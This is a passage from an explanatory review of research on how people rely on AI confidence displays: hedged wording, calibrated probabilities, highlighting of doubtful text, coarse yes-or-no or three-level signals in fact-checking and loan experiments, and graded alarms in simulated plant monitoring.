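| Matched the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
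| Right overall | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Right when the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 88.7% | 90.2% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 40.1% | 47.8% |
| Said they searched the web | 92.9% | 19.1% | 23.2% | 27.0% |

The last row shows that nearly everyone without AI did their own search, but few people with an AI answer did, even though those answers were wrong half the time. Hedging did not significantly raise the overall rate of searching. Within the first-person group, however, people reported searching after 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. Hedges therefore seem to have prompted some checking, but far less than people gave up when they had AI answers.

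First-person hedges significantly raised accuracy, from 63.9% to 72.8%, mostly by reducing overreliance. The hedges were random, so they probably helped partly by making people warier of the AI in general. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group were still right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw hedges.

General wariness is useful when an AI is wrong half the time, but it could do harm when the AI is usually right. In the impersonal group, a hedge raised participants' accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% on questions the AI got wrong, and lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% on questions the AI got right. At those rates, if an AI were right 90% of the time and hedged at random, its hedges would lower participants' accuracy on the hedged questions by about nine percentage points. First-person hedges would lower it by about 2.5 points.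 Hedges need to fall mainly on a good AI's mistakes to help people use it.

Kim and colleagues compared first-person hedges with impersonal ones and found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy. Only first-person hedges differed significantly from no hedges, but that is weaker evidence for the first person than a significant difference between the two kinds would be. The clearest difference was that people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of guidance for designers, recommends first-person hedges but warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire.

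The experiment also shows why researchers should log whether participants check answers as well as ask them. Participants said they had read the linked sources for roughly two thirds of their answers but clicked a link for only about a third. Some may have counted reading a link's title as reading the source. One participant said they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title gave the same answer.

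Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested several introductory phrases and found that people relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The reported rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. With so few responses, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance, but the difference between 4% and 96% is clearly too large for that.

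People also interpret the same word differently. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, review research in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. People also take "possible" to mean a higher chance when it refers to deafness than to insomnia, even if both are equally common. A medical chatbot that always used "possible" for the same probability would therefore still give readers different impressions of how likely a condition is.

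Language models rank expressions of likelihood, such as "possible", in roughly the same order as people do, but assign them different values. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on 11 expressions, and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models generally gave higher numbers, averaging about 51 for "possible" compared with 37 for people. If a model calls a side effect "possible" to mean a 51% chance, the reader may therefore assume a much lower one.

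People also don't treat "likely" and "unlikely" as exact opposites, whose values would add up to 100. Their values add up to about 85, while the models' add up to about 96. Asking the models to explain their numbers made each model more consistent but increased the differences between models. A person who switches chatbots may therefore have to relearn what "unlikely" means.

These tests cover words on their own. How often a model is right when it says "very likely" matters more to a user. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected the probabilities people assign to 115 phrases, such as about 85% for "very likely", and used them to score the phrases in models' answers. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, these scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than two standard methods. On school mathematics problems, they did worse than chance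 because GPT-4o was slightly more likely to use confident phrases when it was wrong.

Duan and colleagues propose learning a separate set of values for each model. Their method, VOCAL, collects a model's answers, notes which phrases each one contains and whether it is right, and finds the value $c$ for each phrase that minimises the average of

$$-z\log c-(1-z)\log(1-c)$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If every answer contains one phrase, the best value is simply the share of answers with that phrase that are right. When an answer contains several phrases, the method averages their values. It also pulls phrases with similar meanings towards each other, because rare ones provide too little data.

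If a model's "very likely" answers are right 60% of the time, an application could replace "very likely" with a phrase that people read as about 60%. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* covers the choice of phrase, using people's average interpretations of hedges to turn a confidence score into words. This would correct a model's habitual overstatement, but readers would still interpret the same phrase differently. A number avoids that problem, though Ulmer and colleagues point out that it may imply more precision than the model has.

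Better wording alone may have little effect on how accurate people think an answer is. In their main experiment, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 Americans one chatbot answer about houseplants, physics or a drug dose. Some answers carried a high or low confidence label, some showed a figure of 85% or 30%, and some included a confident or doubtful sentence with source icons. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62, a difference of only 0.15 points.

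The participants only looked at a screenshot, with nothing to check and no decision to make, so the experiment is weak evidence about behaviour. Opinions don't always predict what people do. In *PaperTrail* (2026), for instance, marking the evidence for each claim lowered trust in the model without changing how much people relied on it.

### Directing checks in a long answer

A reader who notices a doubtful sentence still has to work out what might be wrong with it and how to check it. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system to help with this. They first asked 12 people to read long AI answers, mark whatever seemed uncertain and explain their thinking as they went. These readers questioned everything from single dates to whole passages, as well as pairs of sentences that seemed to contradict each other, such as a claim that astronomers observed an object in 1054 and a claim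 that they first detected it in 1968.

U-Lens highlights doubtful items of all these sizes in the text and lists them beside it, most doubtful first. Clicking on an item opens a card that explains what may be wrong, such as a confusion between two places, and how to check it. The card might suggest searching the web for a date or asking the model to clarify a vague statement. Users can set how doubtful an item must be to appear and how much explanation they want.

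The scores for words, sentences and passages come from a statistical model that estimates whether the text is supported, using signals recorded while the language model was writing it. Mei and colleagues trained the statistical model on 7,059 pieces of text that another AI had judged with the help of web searches. The statistical model learns how those signals relate to factual errors, which avoids the weakness of raw token probabilities.

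In the evaluation, 18 people prepared AI-written background material for an imaginary teammate. Each person worked on one text with U-Lens and another with a simpler display, which labelled each sentence's support as low, medium or high. Both displays used the same statistical model, so the comparison mainly tested how U-Lens presents doubt. Participants had to make exactly five checks on each text, for example by opening a Wikipedia page or asking another model.

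| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on text with no error (out of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Correct judgements about the checked text | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0–5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

With U-Lens, nearly all of the five checks fell on real errors, compared with about three and a quarter with sentence labels. People also spent less time and reported less mental effort, but the difference in correct judgements was not significant. Even with U-Lens, people were wrong about more than a quarter of the items they checked, so directing someone to an error doesn't guarantee that they will recognise it.

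Participants took the main recommended action in fewer than half of the checks they made with U-Lens (43 of 90), and most said they judged each item by the evidence they found. U-Lens gives people a specific question to look into elsewhere, whereas the step-level diagram in the medical experiment gave them material to weigh on the screen. Several participants said U-Lens helped them decide what to ask or search for, which may explain why its detail supported outside checking instead of replacing it. But the U-Lens experiment required five checks, so it can't show how many checks people would make if checking were optional.

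The researchers also chose texts with a moderate number of errors, written by Qwen3-8B, a small model. Even with sentence labels, most checks found an error. A better model would make fewer errors, so more of the highlighted items would probably be correct, and people might lose patience with the list.

Six of the 18 participants worried that U-Lens broke up their reading or narrowed their attention. One participant said they would not verify an unmarked sentence, even if it contained an error, while another spent extra time looking for problems the system had missed. *SpanUQ* advises designers to avoid any visual style that implies unmarked text is verified, but a ranked list of doubtful passages almost inevitably gives that impression. Adding a few randomly chosen unmarked sentences to the list would use up some of users' checks, but it would let them find out how much the highlighting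 misses.

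## How much detail of the AI's estimate should people see?

Suppose an AI estimates a 57% chance that a claim is true. A fact-checking site could show its reviewers that number, a coarse signal such as a yellow light for "uncertain", or a plain recommendation such as "likely true". It could also show nothing and let reviewers judge the claim alone. In economics, information design is the study of which signal leads to the best decisions, given how people actually respond.

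For someone who reasons perfectly and doesn't mind effort, seeing the exact number is never worse than seeing less detail, because they can ignore what they don't need. But a vaguer signal can be better for real people, who may put in less effort of their own when the AI's estimate is precise (effort crowd-out) and who often give its advice the wrong weight.

### How a less informative signal can improve a decision

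Imagine a loan officer who should approve any applicant with more than a 50% chance of repaying. An AI's score uses all the information she has and more, so it is the best estimate available. But she averages it with her own estimate. If the score is 55% and her estimate is 40%, she arrives at 47.5% and refuses a loan that would probably be repaid.

Now the AI tells her only that the score is above 50%. If scores above 50% average 80%, she takes the midpoint of 40% and 80%, which is 60%, and approves the loan. She makes a better decision with less information because she can no longer see that the case was marginal. The message is also true, unlike the exaggerated confidence scores described two sections earlier.

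Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, develop this idea for any decision between two options. They prove that if a person incorrectly combines their own estimate with the AI's score, a designer who knew that person's estimate could always find a yes-or-no signal that works better for them than the exact score. The proof needs only mild conditions, such as that a higher score never makes the person less willing to approve.

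Designers rarely know the person's own estimate. In that case, Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the best threshold is roughly the one the AI would use if it decided alone. If a repaid loan gains $g$ and an unpaid one loses $l$, the AI should approve when the chance of repayment is above

$$\frac{l}{g+l}$$

The threshold is 50% when the stakes are equal, and 75% when a bad loan costs three times what a good one earns. The result is a good approximation when a small change in the threshold would not greatly change who follows the signal, and when the people who follow it have fairly typical cases.

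A yes-or-no signal has a drawback even for the officer in the example. Suppose her own estimate is 15% and the AI's score is 90%. She arrives at 52.5% and approves if she sees the score, but arrives at 47.5% and refuses if she sees only "above 50%". The signal makes weak scores look stronger and strong scores look weaker, so its overall effect depends on how often each distortion changes her decision.

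In *Paternalistic Information Design*, Braghieri (2026) states that categories must be both "safe" and "lossless" to remove all the harm from biased reasoning. Categories are safe if people respond to each one with the right action despite their bias, and lossless if they keep all the detail a perfect reasoner would need. In the loan example, "above 50%" is lossless because the right action is the same for every score it covers, but it isn't safe because an officer with a low enough estimate of her own still refuses the loan. Braghieri also finds that bias is hardest to correct in this way where good information is most valuable.

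### Predicting accuracy from one curve

A scale from 0 to 100% can be divided in endless ways, so nobody could test every possible signal on people. In the working paper *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky offer a shortcut for tasks with two possible answers. They show people the AI's exact estimates, record how often people are right at each one, and use the resulting curve to predict the effect of other signals.

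Let $x$ be the AI's estimate of the probability that a claim is true, and assume it is calibrated. Let $V(x)$ be the probability that a person who sees $x$ classifies the claim correctly. $V(x)$ reflects everything the person does after seeing the estimate, including any searching, laziness or bad reasoning, so the method doesn't need a theory of why people behave as they do.

A coarse signal groups several estimates and conveys their average. If people see message $k$ on a share $q_k$ of claims, and a fraction $x_k$ of those claims are true, the method predicts an accuracy of

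$$\sum_k q_k\,V(x_k)$$

The best signal depends on the shape of $V$. In the experiment described below, people were right about 67% of the time when they saw an estimate of 33%, and about 69% of the time when they saw 69%. If the two estimates are equally common, showing the exact numbers gives an average accuracy of about 68%. Grouping them means showing 51% in every case, and people who saw 51% were right only about 62% of the time. Grouping therefore lowers accuracy by about six percentage points, because $V$ dips between 33% and 69%.

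If the curve never bends the other way, it is convex, and no grouping can beat the exact estimate. Chen and colleagues applied this test to their doctor's decision quality. They derived their curve from assumptions about a rational person, but researchers can measure $V$ directly. Grouping makes no difference where $V$ is a straight line and helps where it bulges upwards. For instance, people might check carefully at 50% but stop checking when the estimate is slightly higher or lower. Hiding those moderate estimates would then keep them checking.

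The same curve shows when to leave people out. An AI that decides alone gives the likelier answer, so it is right with probability $x$ or $1-x$, whichever is larger. The best available accuracy at each estimate is therefore

$$W(x)=\max\{V(x),\;x,\;1-x\}$$

Automating the decision is more accurate wherever $V(x)$ is below the larger of $x$ and $1-x$. A perfect reasoner would never fall below that level, because they could always copy the AI's answer. People who fall below it lose accuracy by departing from that answer.

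All of this assumes that only the probability conveyed affects people's accuracy. People who see an exact 57% must be as accurate, on average, as people who see a category in which 57% of claims are true, whatever the wording and however much the estimates within the category vary.

The assumption holds if people's own information is independent of the AI's, given whether the claim is true. It can still hold if people adjust their effort to the probability they see, or misjudge that probability in a consistent way. It fails badly if people have the same information as the AI. In that case, when the AI's actual estimate is 50%, the person can only guess and is right half the time. But if the AI displays "50%" for a mixture of claims that are certain to be true and claims that are certain to be false, the person can tell which is which and is always right.

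### The fact-checking experiment

To measure $V$, Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 Americans to judge 30 statements each from a database of true and false claims about material on Wikipedia. The screen showed the statement, the AI's estimate, a link to a Google search and a slider for the participant's own estimate of the probability that the statement was true. The researchers counted any answer above 50% as "true". Participants earned 35 cents for each correct classification and could also win $20, with a chance that rose with their accuracy. They saw the right answer after every statement.

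The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers had calibrated its estimates. On its own it would have been right 73.3% of the time, and participants who saw its estimates were right 73.5% of the time. But how participants compared with the AI depended heavily on its estimate. When the estimate was 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, so their own judgment clearly helped. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than they would have by copying it.

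Participants seem to have trusted their own findings too much. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true. The researchers modeled how participants combined their own information with the AI's, and estimated that correcting overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1 points. If that is right, convincing people that the AI is good would do little to reduce underreliance here. However, the model needs extra assumptions, and the analysis was not preregistered.

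Participants also checked less when the AI's confidence was high. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the estimate was 100% than when it was 50%, and they clicked the search link less often. Some of this difference probably arose because the statements with high-confidence estimates were also slightly easier for people. A second experiment, which showed participants the estimate for some statements and not for others, gives a better measure of the display's own effect.

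In that experiment, 2,000 new participants judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies. The three-level policy grouped the AI's estimates into below 40%, 40–68% and above 68%. Participants saw the average for the group (24%, 57% or 81%) instead of a coloured light or a word. This separates the effect of losing detail from any effect of colour or wording, but it means the experiment did not test a traffic light as people would normally see one.

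Under selective automation, the AI judged the statements for which its confidence was fairly high, and people judged the rest. In one version of this policy, people saw the AI's exact estimate, while in the other they knew only that 57% of the remaining statements were true. The effort figures in the table count automated statements as zero.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Said they used an outside source | Time per statement |
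|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI estimate | 67.3% | 68.9% | 69.4% | 48.3 seconds |
| Three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% | 63.3% | 44.6 seconds |
| Exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 63.0% | 44.6 seconds |
| Selective automation, exact probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 27.3% | 20.0 seconds |
| Selective automation, no estimate on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% | 21.8% | 16.0 seconds |

The predictions, based on the first experiment, were all within 1.6 points of the results. The main error was for people who saw no estimate, who did better than predicted. This is probably because the assumption fails slightly. Even without an estimate, people benefit from some statements being easy, and these tend to be easy for the AI too.

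Showing three levels worked as well as showing the exact probability. The 0.2-point difference in favour of three levels could easily be due to chance. The measured $V$ is close to three joined straight lines, so three categories lose almost nothing. But the coarser signal did not bring back any checking. Participants used outside sources and clicked the search link about as often as with the exact number, and spent about as much time.

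Showing the exact probability reduced the three measures of effort by about 8–11% compared with showing nothing, but raised accuracy by 3.5 points. Checking fell most where it was least needed. Use of outside sources dropped by 10.6 points when the AI's estimate was above 75% and by 7.4 points when it was below 25%, but by only 2.9 points in between. This is better evidence that a probability can direct people's checking than the experiments on confidence scores discussed earlier, which did not record searches. However, the probability only led people to check less in confident cases, and did not lead them to check more in doubtful ones.

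The drop in effort seems to have done little harm. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that it made participants' own information 2.7 points less accurate on statements the AI considered probably false, and hardly changed its accuracy on other statements. One reason may be that the checks were not very effective to begin with. Participants knew that about 65% of the statements were true, so they could have been right about that often by always answering "true". With a search engine but no AI, they were right 68.9% of the time.

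### Letting the AI decide some cases alone

Selective automation was the most accurate policy and took less than half as much of people's time as showing them every estimate. It was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone because a person with a search engine can improve on the AI's answers in uncertain cases. People who saw exact probabilities were 2.6 points less accurate than selective automation because they overruled good advice when the AI was confident.

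When the AI decided the confident cases itself, showing people its estimates on the others made little difference. The two versions differed by 0.2 points, which is well within chance. An estimate between 33% and 69% contains little information, so people lose little when it is hidden. The confident estimates would help people most, but people did worse than the AI on those cases anyway.

The researchers also asked whether collecting people's own probabilities and combining them statistically with the AI's would improve accuracy. They estimate that the best such combination would be right 75.3% of the time, barely above the 74.9% for selective automation. A better display could therefore add little accuracy, at least for this group of people and this AI.

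However, under selective automation, no person checks the cases the AI decides. A rough calculation from the reported figures suggests that the AI decided a little over half the statements and got about one in six of those wrong. Letting participants decide them would still have been worse, because they would have introduced more errors than they removed. But this advantage depends on the AI's estimates staying calibrated. If the AI began to make confident mistakes on a new kind of claim, people who saw only the claims it was unsure about would be unlikely to notice. Checking a random sample of the automated cases would be one way to detect such mistakes.

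Many organisations can't automate decisions, for legal or other reasons, and might be tempted to exaggerate the AI's confidence so that people follow it more often. Agarwal and colleagues calculate what would happen if their system displayed 100% whenever the real estimate was at least 75%, and 0% whenever it was 32% or lower. If people took these numbers at face value, accuracy would be 74.7%, nearly as high as with automation. But people who see the right answers will eventually learn that "100%" covers everything from 75% upwards. They would then treat it as a coarse signal, and accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for showing the real estimate.

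GPT-4o is now an old model. To estimate what a better one would change, the researchers applied the same $V$ to estimates from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements.

| AI | AI alone | People see exact probability | Selective automation | Share left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no web search | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

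With GPT-4o, people who saw the exact probability did slightly better than the AI alone. With the newer model they would do 3.4 points worse, because there are many more confident estimates for them to overrule. Selective automation would still send about one statement in seven to people, but would gain only 0.3 points from their help. Most of these statements are near the edge of the range where people do better, so people help only a little with each.

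No one judged statements with the newer model's help, so these figures hold only if people would treat its estimates as they treated GPT-4o's. They might trust a better AI more after seeing it succeed. The accuracy figures are also too low for both models, because some of the database's labels are wrong. The researchers examined 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's supposed errors and found that in 12 of them the label was wrong or the answer was ambiguous. If that small sample is typical, the model's real error rate is closer to 5% than 14%, and people would have even fewer errors to correct.

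### The loan experiment

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested their yes-or-no signal on 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each specialist reviewed real applications from the lender Home Credit and decided whether to approve them. The specialists saw the size of the loan, the applicant's age, income and time in their current job, and three credit scores. The researchers knew which applicants had repaid on time, and they gave the specialists a 10-cent bonus for every correct decision.

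The AI was trained on data from about 300,000 of the lender's applicants and used all the information the specialists saw, and more. After ten practice cases, each specialist judged ten applications under each of five conditions, in random order. One condition had no AI. Another showed the AI's exact score, which was its estimated chance of repayment. The other three showed only whether the score was above or below a threshold, set at 30%, 50% or 70%.

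With the 50% threshold, specialists were right 74% of the time, 4 points more than with the exact score and 6 points more than with no AI. They took 42.6 seconds per application, about 3 seconds (7%) less than with the exact score. Adjusting for which applications appeared in each condition reduces the accuracy gain to 2.9 points, which is still significant.

Whether a coarse signal helped depended on its threshold. With thresholds of 30% and 70%, specialists did no better than they did without AI. A "yes" at the 30% threshold includes many applicants who will probably default, and a "no" at 70% includes many who will probably repay, so following either message leads to mistakes. The message had the same wording at all three thresholds, so a simple "yes" or "no" was probably not enough by itself to improve decisions.

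The signal worked mainly by getting specialists to approve good applicants they would otherwise have refused. It had the most effect when the specialists' own estimate was between about a third and two thirds. Specialists who were very sure of their own view still overruled it.

They should not have done so. The AI alone was right 82% of the time, and the researchers found that the specialists' own estimates added no information about who would repay beyond the AI's score. The specialists could not look up anything outside the application, and the AI had already used everything in it, so their best strategy was to follow the AI every time. Even with the most successful display, they were 8 percentage points less accurate than the AI alone.

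Specialists therefore became more accurate by agreeing with the AI more often. Nothing in the experiment indicates that they monitored the AI more closely with the yes-or-no signal. They decided faster, which if anything suggests less scrutiny. Dreyfuss and Hoong interpret the saved time as a lighter mental load, since a specialist doesn't have to work out what a score of 63% implies. The signal benefits a lender with thousands of applications and an AI that is more accurate than its staff. But it corrects underreliance, and it would make overreliance worse if the AI's recommendations were bad.

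Given a choice at the end, 69 specialists chose the exact score, 45 chose a yes-or-no signal and 35 chose no AI. Many also preferred a threshold above 50%, perhaps because lenders train their staff to pick out clearly good applicants. If an organisation lets people choose their own display, they may therefore not choose the one that leads to the most accurate decisions.

### Why the two experiments disagree

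The following table compares the four choices. Neither experiment tested all of them.

| What people saw | Fact-checkers' accuracy | Loan specialists' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 72.3% | 69.8% |
| Three levels | 72.5% | Not tested |
| Yes or no | Not tested | 73.8% |
| Nothing | 68.9% | 67.8% |
| *AI alone* | *73.3%* | *82%* |

The most important difference is whether people could add anything to the AI's estimate. Fact-checkers could search the web, which GPT-4o could not, and they were right 62% of the time when it was completely uncertain. They needed to see that uncertainty, which a yes-or-no signal would have hidden, because their own findings should count most in those cases. The loan specialists had no cases where their own judgement deserved more weight, so telling them that a score was marginal only encouraged them to replace the AI's judgement with a worse one.

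Agarwal and colleagues' data support this explanation. For their fact-checkers, showing the exact probability was best for accuracy. The researchers then recalculated the best signal for the same people and task, assuming the designer wants people to agree with the AI whether or not it is right. The best signal became a yes-or-no recommendation with the cutoff just above 50%. In the loan experiment, the goals of accuracy and agreement happened to coincide.

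The results don't contradict the method based on $V$, either. The method assumes that only the probability conveyed matters, which isn't true when people and the AI draw on the same information, as they did with the loans. Dreyfuss and Hoong point this out and say they are running further experiments in which specialists have information the AI lacks, such as an interview with the applicant. Those will be a much better test of whether a yes-or-no signal helps people who are worth consulting.

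Other differences may have contributed. The loan specialists were professionals, who may be more reluctant than amateurs to take outside advice. Agarwal and colleagues found that their fact-checkers were overconfident but did not distrust the AI, and they note that an earlier study of radiologists found the reverse. Coarsening the AI's estimate might help more with one of these biases than with the other.

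*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* directly compares a bare answer with an answer plus probabilities on multiple-choice questions. The AI was right on six questions out of ten, and each group had 20 people. On visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities for every option were right 60.5% of the time, the highest of the four groups with AI help, but the groups did not differ significantly. On questions from a law-school admission test, people who saw probabilities scored 47.0%, and people who saw only the answer scored 48.5%. Those who saw probabilities corrected more of the AI's errors (35.0% compared with 27.5%) but accepted fewer of its right answers (55.0% compared with 62.5%).

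That paper also estimates that selective automation would have raised accuracy on the puzzles from 60.5% to 69.5%. This meant accepting the AI's answer whenever its top probability was well ahead of the next one, and otherwise keeping the person's answer. The researchers calculated this afterwards from existing answers and did not test the rule on a new group, so the estimate may be too optimistic. But it is consistent with the fact-checking result that people lose more accuracy by overruling confident advice than any change of format recovers.

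### Choosing categories that prompt checks

A designer who wants people to keep checking needs to choose categories for that purpose. In the loan experiment, people could only approve or refuse, so one dividing line was enough. When people can also look something up, the signal has to show when to do that.

In the earlier example of 100 claims, where a right answer is worth £1 and a check costs 20p, accurate scores led the person to check only the 20 doubtful claims. A bare recommendation would prompt no checks, but marking those 20 claims as "unsure" would work as well as showing the exact percentages.

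In this example the dividing lines should be at 20% and 80%, because a check is worth more than it costs when the estimate falls between them. This is a good argument for three levels over two whenever people can find out more. The weakness of fixed categories is that the right lines depend on the cost of a check and the cost of a mistake. If a check costs 5p, the lines should be at 5% and 95%, and if a mistake costs £10 instead of £1, they should be further apart still. An exact probability lets people with different costs and stakes draw their own lines, if they can do so sensibly.

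The organisation that designs the categories may also want different cases checked than the person doing the checking does. Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, models a provider that shares the losses from mistakes with a decision-maker, who pays to open a review. The provider does best by designing its categories around the points at which the decision-maker starts or stops reviewing. This can put cases that call for opposite decisions into the same category and direct reviews to the wrong cases. The person and the AI together may then do worse than the better of the two alone, even though nobody in the model reasons badly. Making the decision-maker bear more of the losses reduces the problem.

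## Do graded alarms keep people cross-checking?

Alarm designers have chosen dividing lines like these for decades. The simplest alarm is a very coarse signal, such as a light that stays green while readings look normal and turns red when they don't. In several alarm experiments, people could press a button to check the raw data, and researchers counted how often they did. Few experiments on confidence displays recorded checking so directly.

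The designer of a two-level alarm must decide how abnormal a reading has to be before the light turns red. Missing a real fault usually does more harm than a false alarm, so designers tend to set the threshold low. Clark and Bustamante (2008), in *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*, point out that this "fail-safe" approach catches nearly every problem but makes most alarms false when problems are rare.

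### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a tool designed to flag a chatbot's wrong answers flags 90% of them, along with 10% of the right ones. The results for 1,000 answers depend heavily on how often the chatbot is wrong.

| Chatbot's error rate | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 99.9 | 99% |

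The tool is equally good in every row. As the chatbot improves, there are fewer errors to find, while the number of right answers flagged by mistake hardly changes. If a share $p$ of cases are faulty, and the alarm goes off for a share $h$ of faulty cases and a share $f$ of normal ones, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are true}=\frac{p\,h}{p\,h+(1-p)\,f}$$

People who get many false alarms may start to ignore them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Or they may check every alarm and neglect their other work.

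### Checking alarms against raw data

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied both reactions in four experiments with 256 students, who played operators in a chemical plant. About every ten seconds a container arrived and a light showed whether its contents seemed acceptable. Students could send the container to be reworked or let it pass. They also earned points for a second task, ordering chemicals, which required subtracting one number from another.

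The alarm caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied how many containers were faulty so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true, depending on the group. Students practised on 100 containers with feedback, then learned the true figures.

In the first experiment, the students had no way to check whether an alarm was true. Of the 35 whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ended up ignoring at least nine in ten. Most of the others responded to some alarms and ignored the rest.

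The second experiment, with 80 new students, added a check button that opened an image showing whether the container was faulty. The image was always accurate. Each check took about eight seconds, during which the student could not work on orders.

The button almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect. Checking was the most common response in every group except the one with 90% true alarms, where students mostly accepted alarms without checking. Students with 10% true alarms checked nearly all of them, although Manzey and colleagues had expected the least checking at both extremes, where alarms are equally predictable. These students also made the right decision on 98% of alarms, compared with 87% for students whose alarms were usually true.

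All this checking left students less time for the other task. In the three groups with the least reliable alarms, they completed about 61 orders per session, compared with 75 in the first experiment. The researchers call this "over-checking", and the scoring supports that description. A right decision about a container earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so checking an alarm with a 10% chance of being true earned 0.4 points more on average than ignoring it. An order earned 1.5 points and took about ten seconds, so eight seconds of ordering earned about 1.2 points.

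The students' behaviour was the opposite of complacency. They may have felt that missing a fault in a chemical plant was worse than the points implied. Manzey and colleagues also suggest that people find it easier to forgive themselves for wrongly following an alarm than for wrongly ignoring one.

The third experiment made a check take about 14 seconds. Students checked slightly less, but the pattern across the groups stayed the same. The fourth went back to the shorter check and added a third task. Students whose alarms were true 10% of the time now ignored most of them, and students whose alarms were true 70% of the time accepted most of them without checking. Adding a task seems to have discouraged checking much more than lengthening the check did, at least over the range tested.

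In the second experiment, students also checked about 40% of green lights when a green light was right 93% of the time, but almost none when it was right 98% of the time. With the third task, they checked only about 9% of the green lights that were right 93% of the time. When a display highlights doubtful text, an error in the unmarked text is like a fault behind a green light. People can learn to check unmarked cases, but these students had learned how often the green light was wrong and had time to act on it.

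### Adding an intermediate level

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm, which has one or more intermediate levels to show how probable the event is. A second threshold might divide the red alarms into red for "faulty" and amber for "possibly faulty". People could then act on red alarms at once and check only the amber ones. A three-level signal might direct a fact-checker's searches in a similar way.

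In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey tested this on 60 people in the same simulated plant. Of the 100 containers, 30 were faulty. Both the two-level and the three-level alarm gave 68 alerts, about 29 of them true, so the alarms differed only in whether the alerts came in one colour or two. Half the participants in each group could check the raw data.

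| Alert | Number | Share true | Repaired, no check available | Checked, when possible | Repaired without checking, when a check was possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level, red | 68 | 43% | 70% | 92% | 1% |
| Three-level, amber | 52 | 29% | 31% | 92% | 1% |
| Three-level, red | 16 | 88% | 99% | 37% | 63% |

When they could check, people with the two-level alarm made about 63 checks each, and people with the three-level alarm made about 54. The whole reduction came from red alerts. People with the three-level alarm accepted about ten of these without checking, which led to roughly one unnecessary repair. They checked amber alerts exactly as often as the two-level group checked its red alerts, which were not split into red and amber. The extra level let people skip some checks that were unlikely to change their decision, but it did not prompt any new ones. Seeing an AI's exact probabilities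 had a similar effect on fact-checkers.

The three-level alarm reduced wrong decisions only for people who could not check. When people could check, they made few errors regardless of how many levels the alarm had.

People with the three-level alarm also completed more orders, whether or not they could check. Wiczorek and Manzey report that checking reduced performance on the ordering task with the two-level alarm but not with the three-level one. The evidence for this difference is weak, because the test of whether checking reduced performance more with one alarm than with the other was far from significant. If the difference were real, it would be a strong argument for the extra level.

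The advantage also seems to depend on checks being easy. *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* (Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey) reports two later studies in which likelihood alarms were no better than two-level ones when checking the raw data was harder. Changing the proportions of the different alerts made no difference to performance either.

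### When people merge the levels

An alarm with more levels gives more information, but people may not use it. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk gave 44 students an alarm with two, three or four levels and no way to check it. The four-level alarm split the doubtful alerts into amber alerts, which were true half the time, and yellow alerts, which were true 18% of the time. Each of the three alarms gave 68 alerts.

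The table shows how many alerts of each colour led to a repair. The last two columns are estimates based on these counts and the share of alerts of each colour that were true, assuming students could not tell true alerts from false ones of the same colour.

| Alarm | Red | Amber | Yellow | Unnecessary repairs | Faulty containers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 38 of 68 | – | – | 22 | 14 |
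| Three levels | 16 of 16 | – | 12 of 52 | 10 | 12 |
| Four levels | 16 of 16 | 12 of 18 | 1 of 34 | 9 | 10 |

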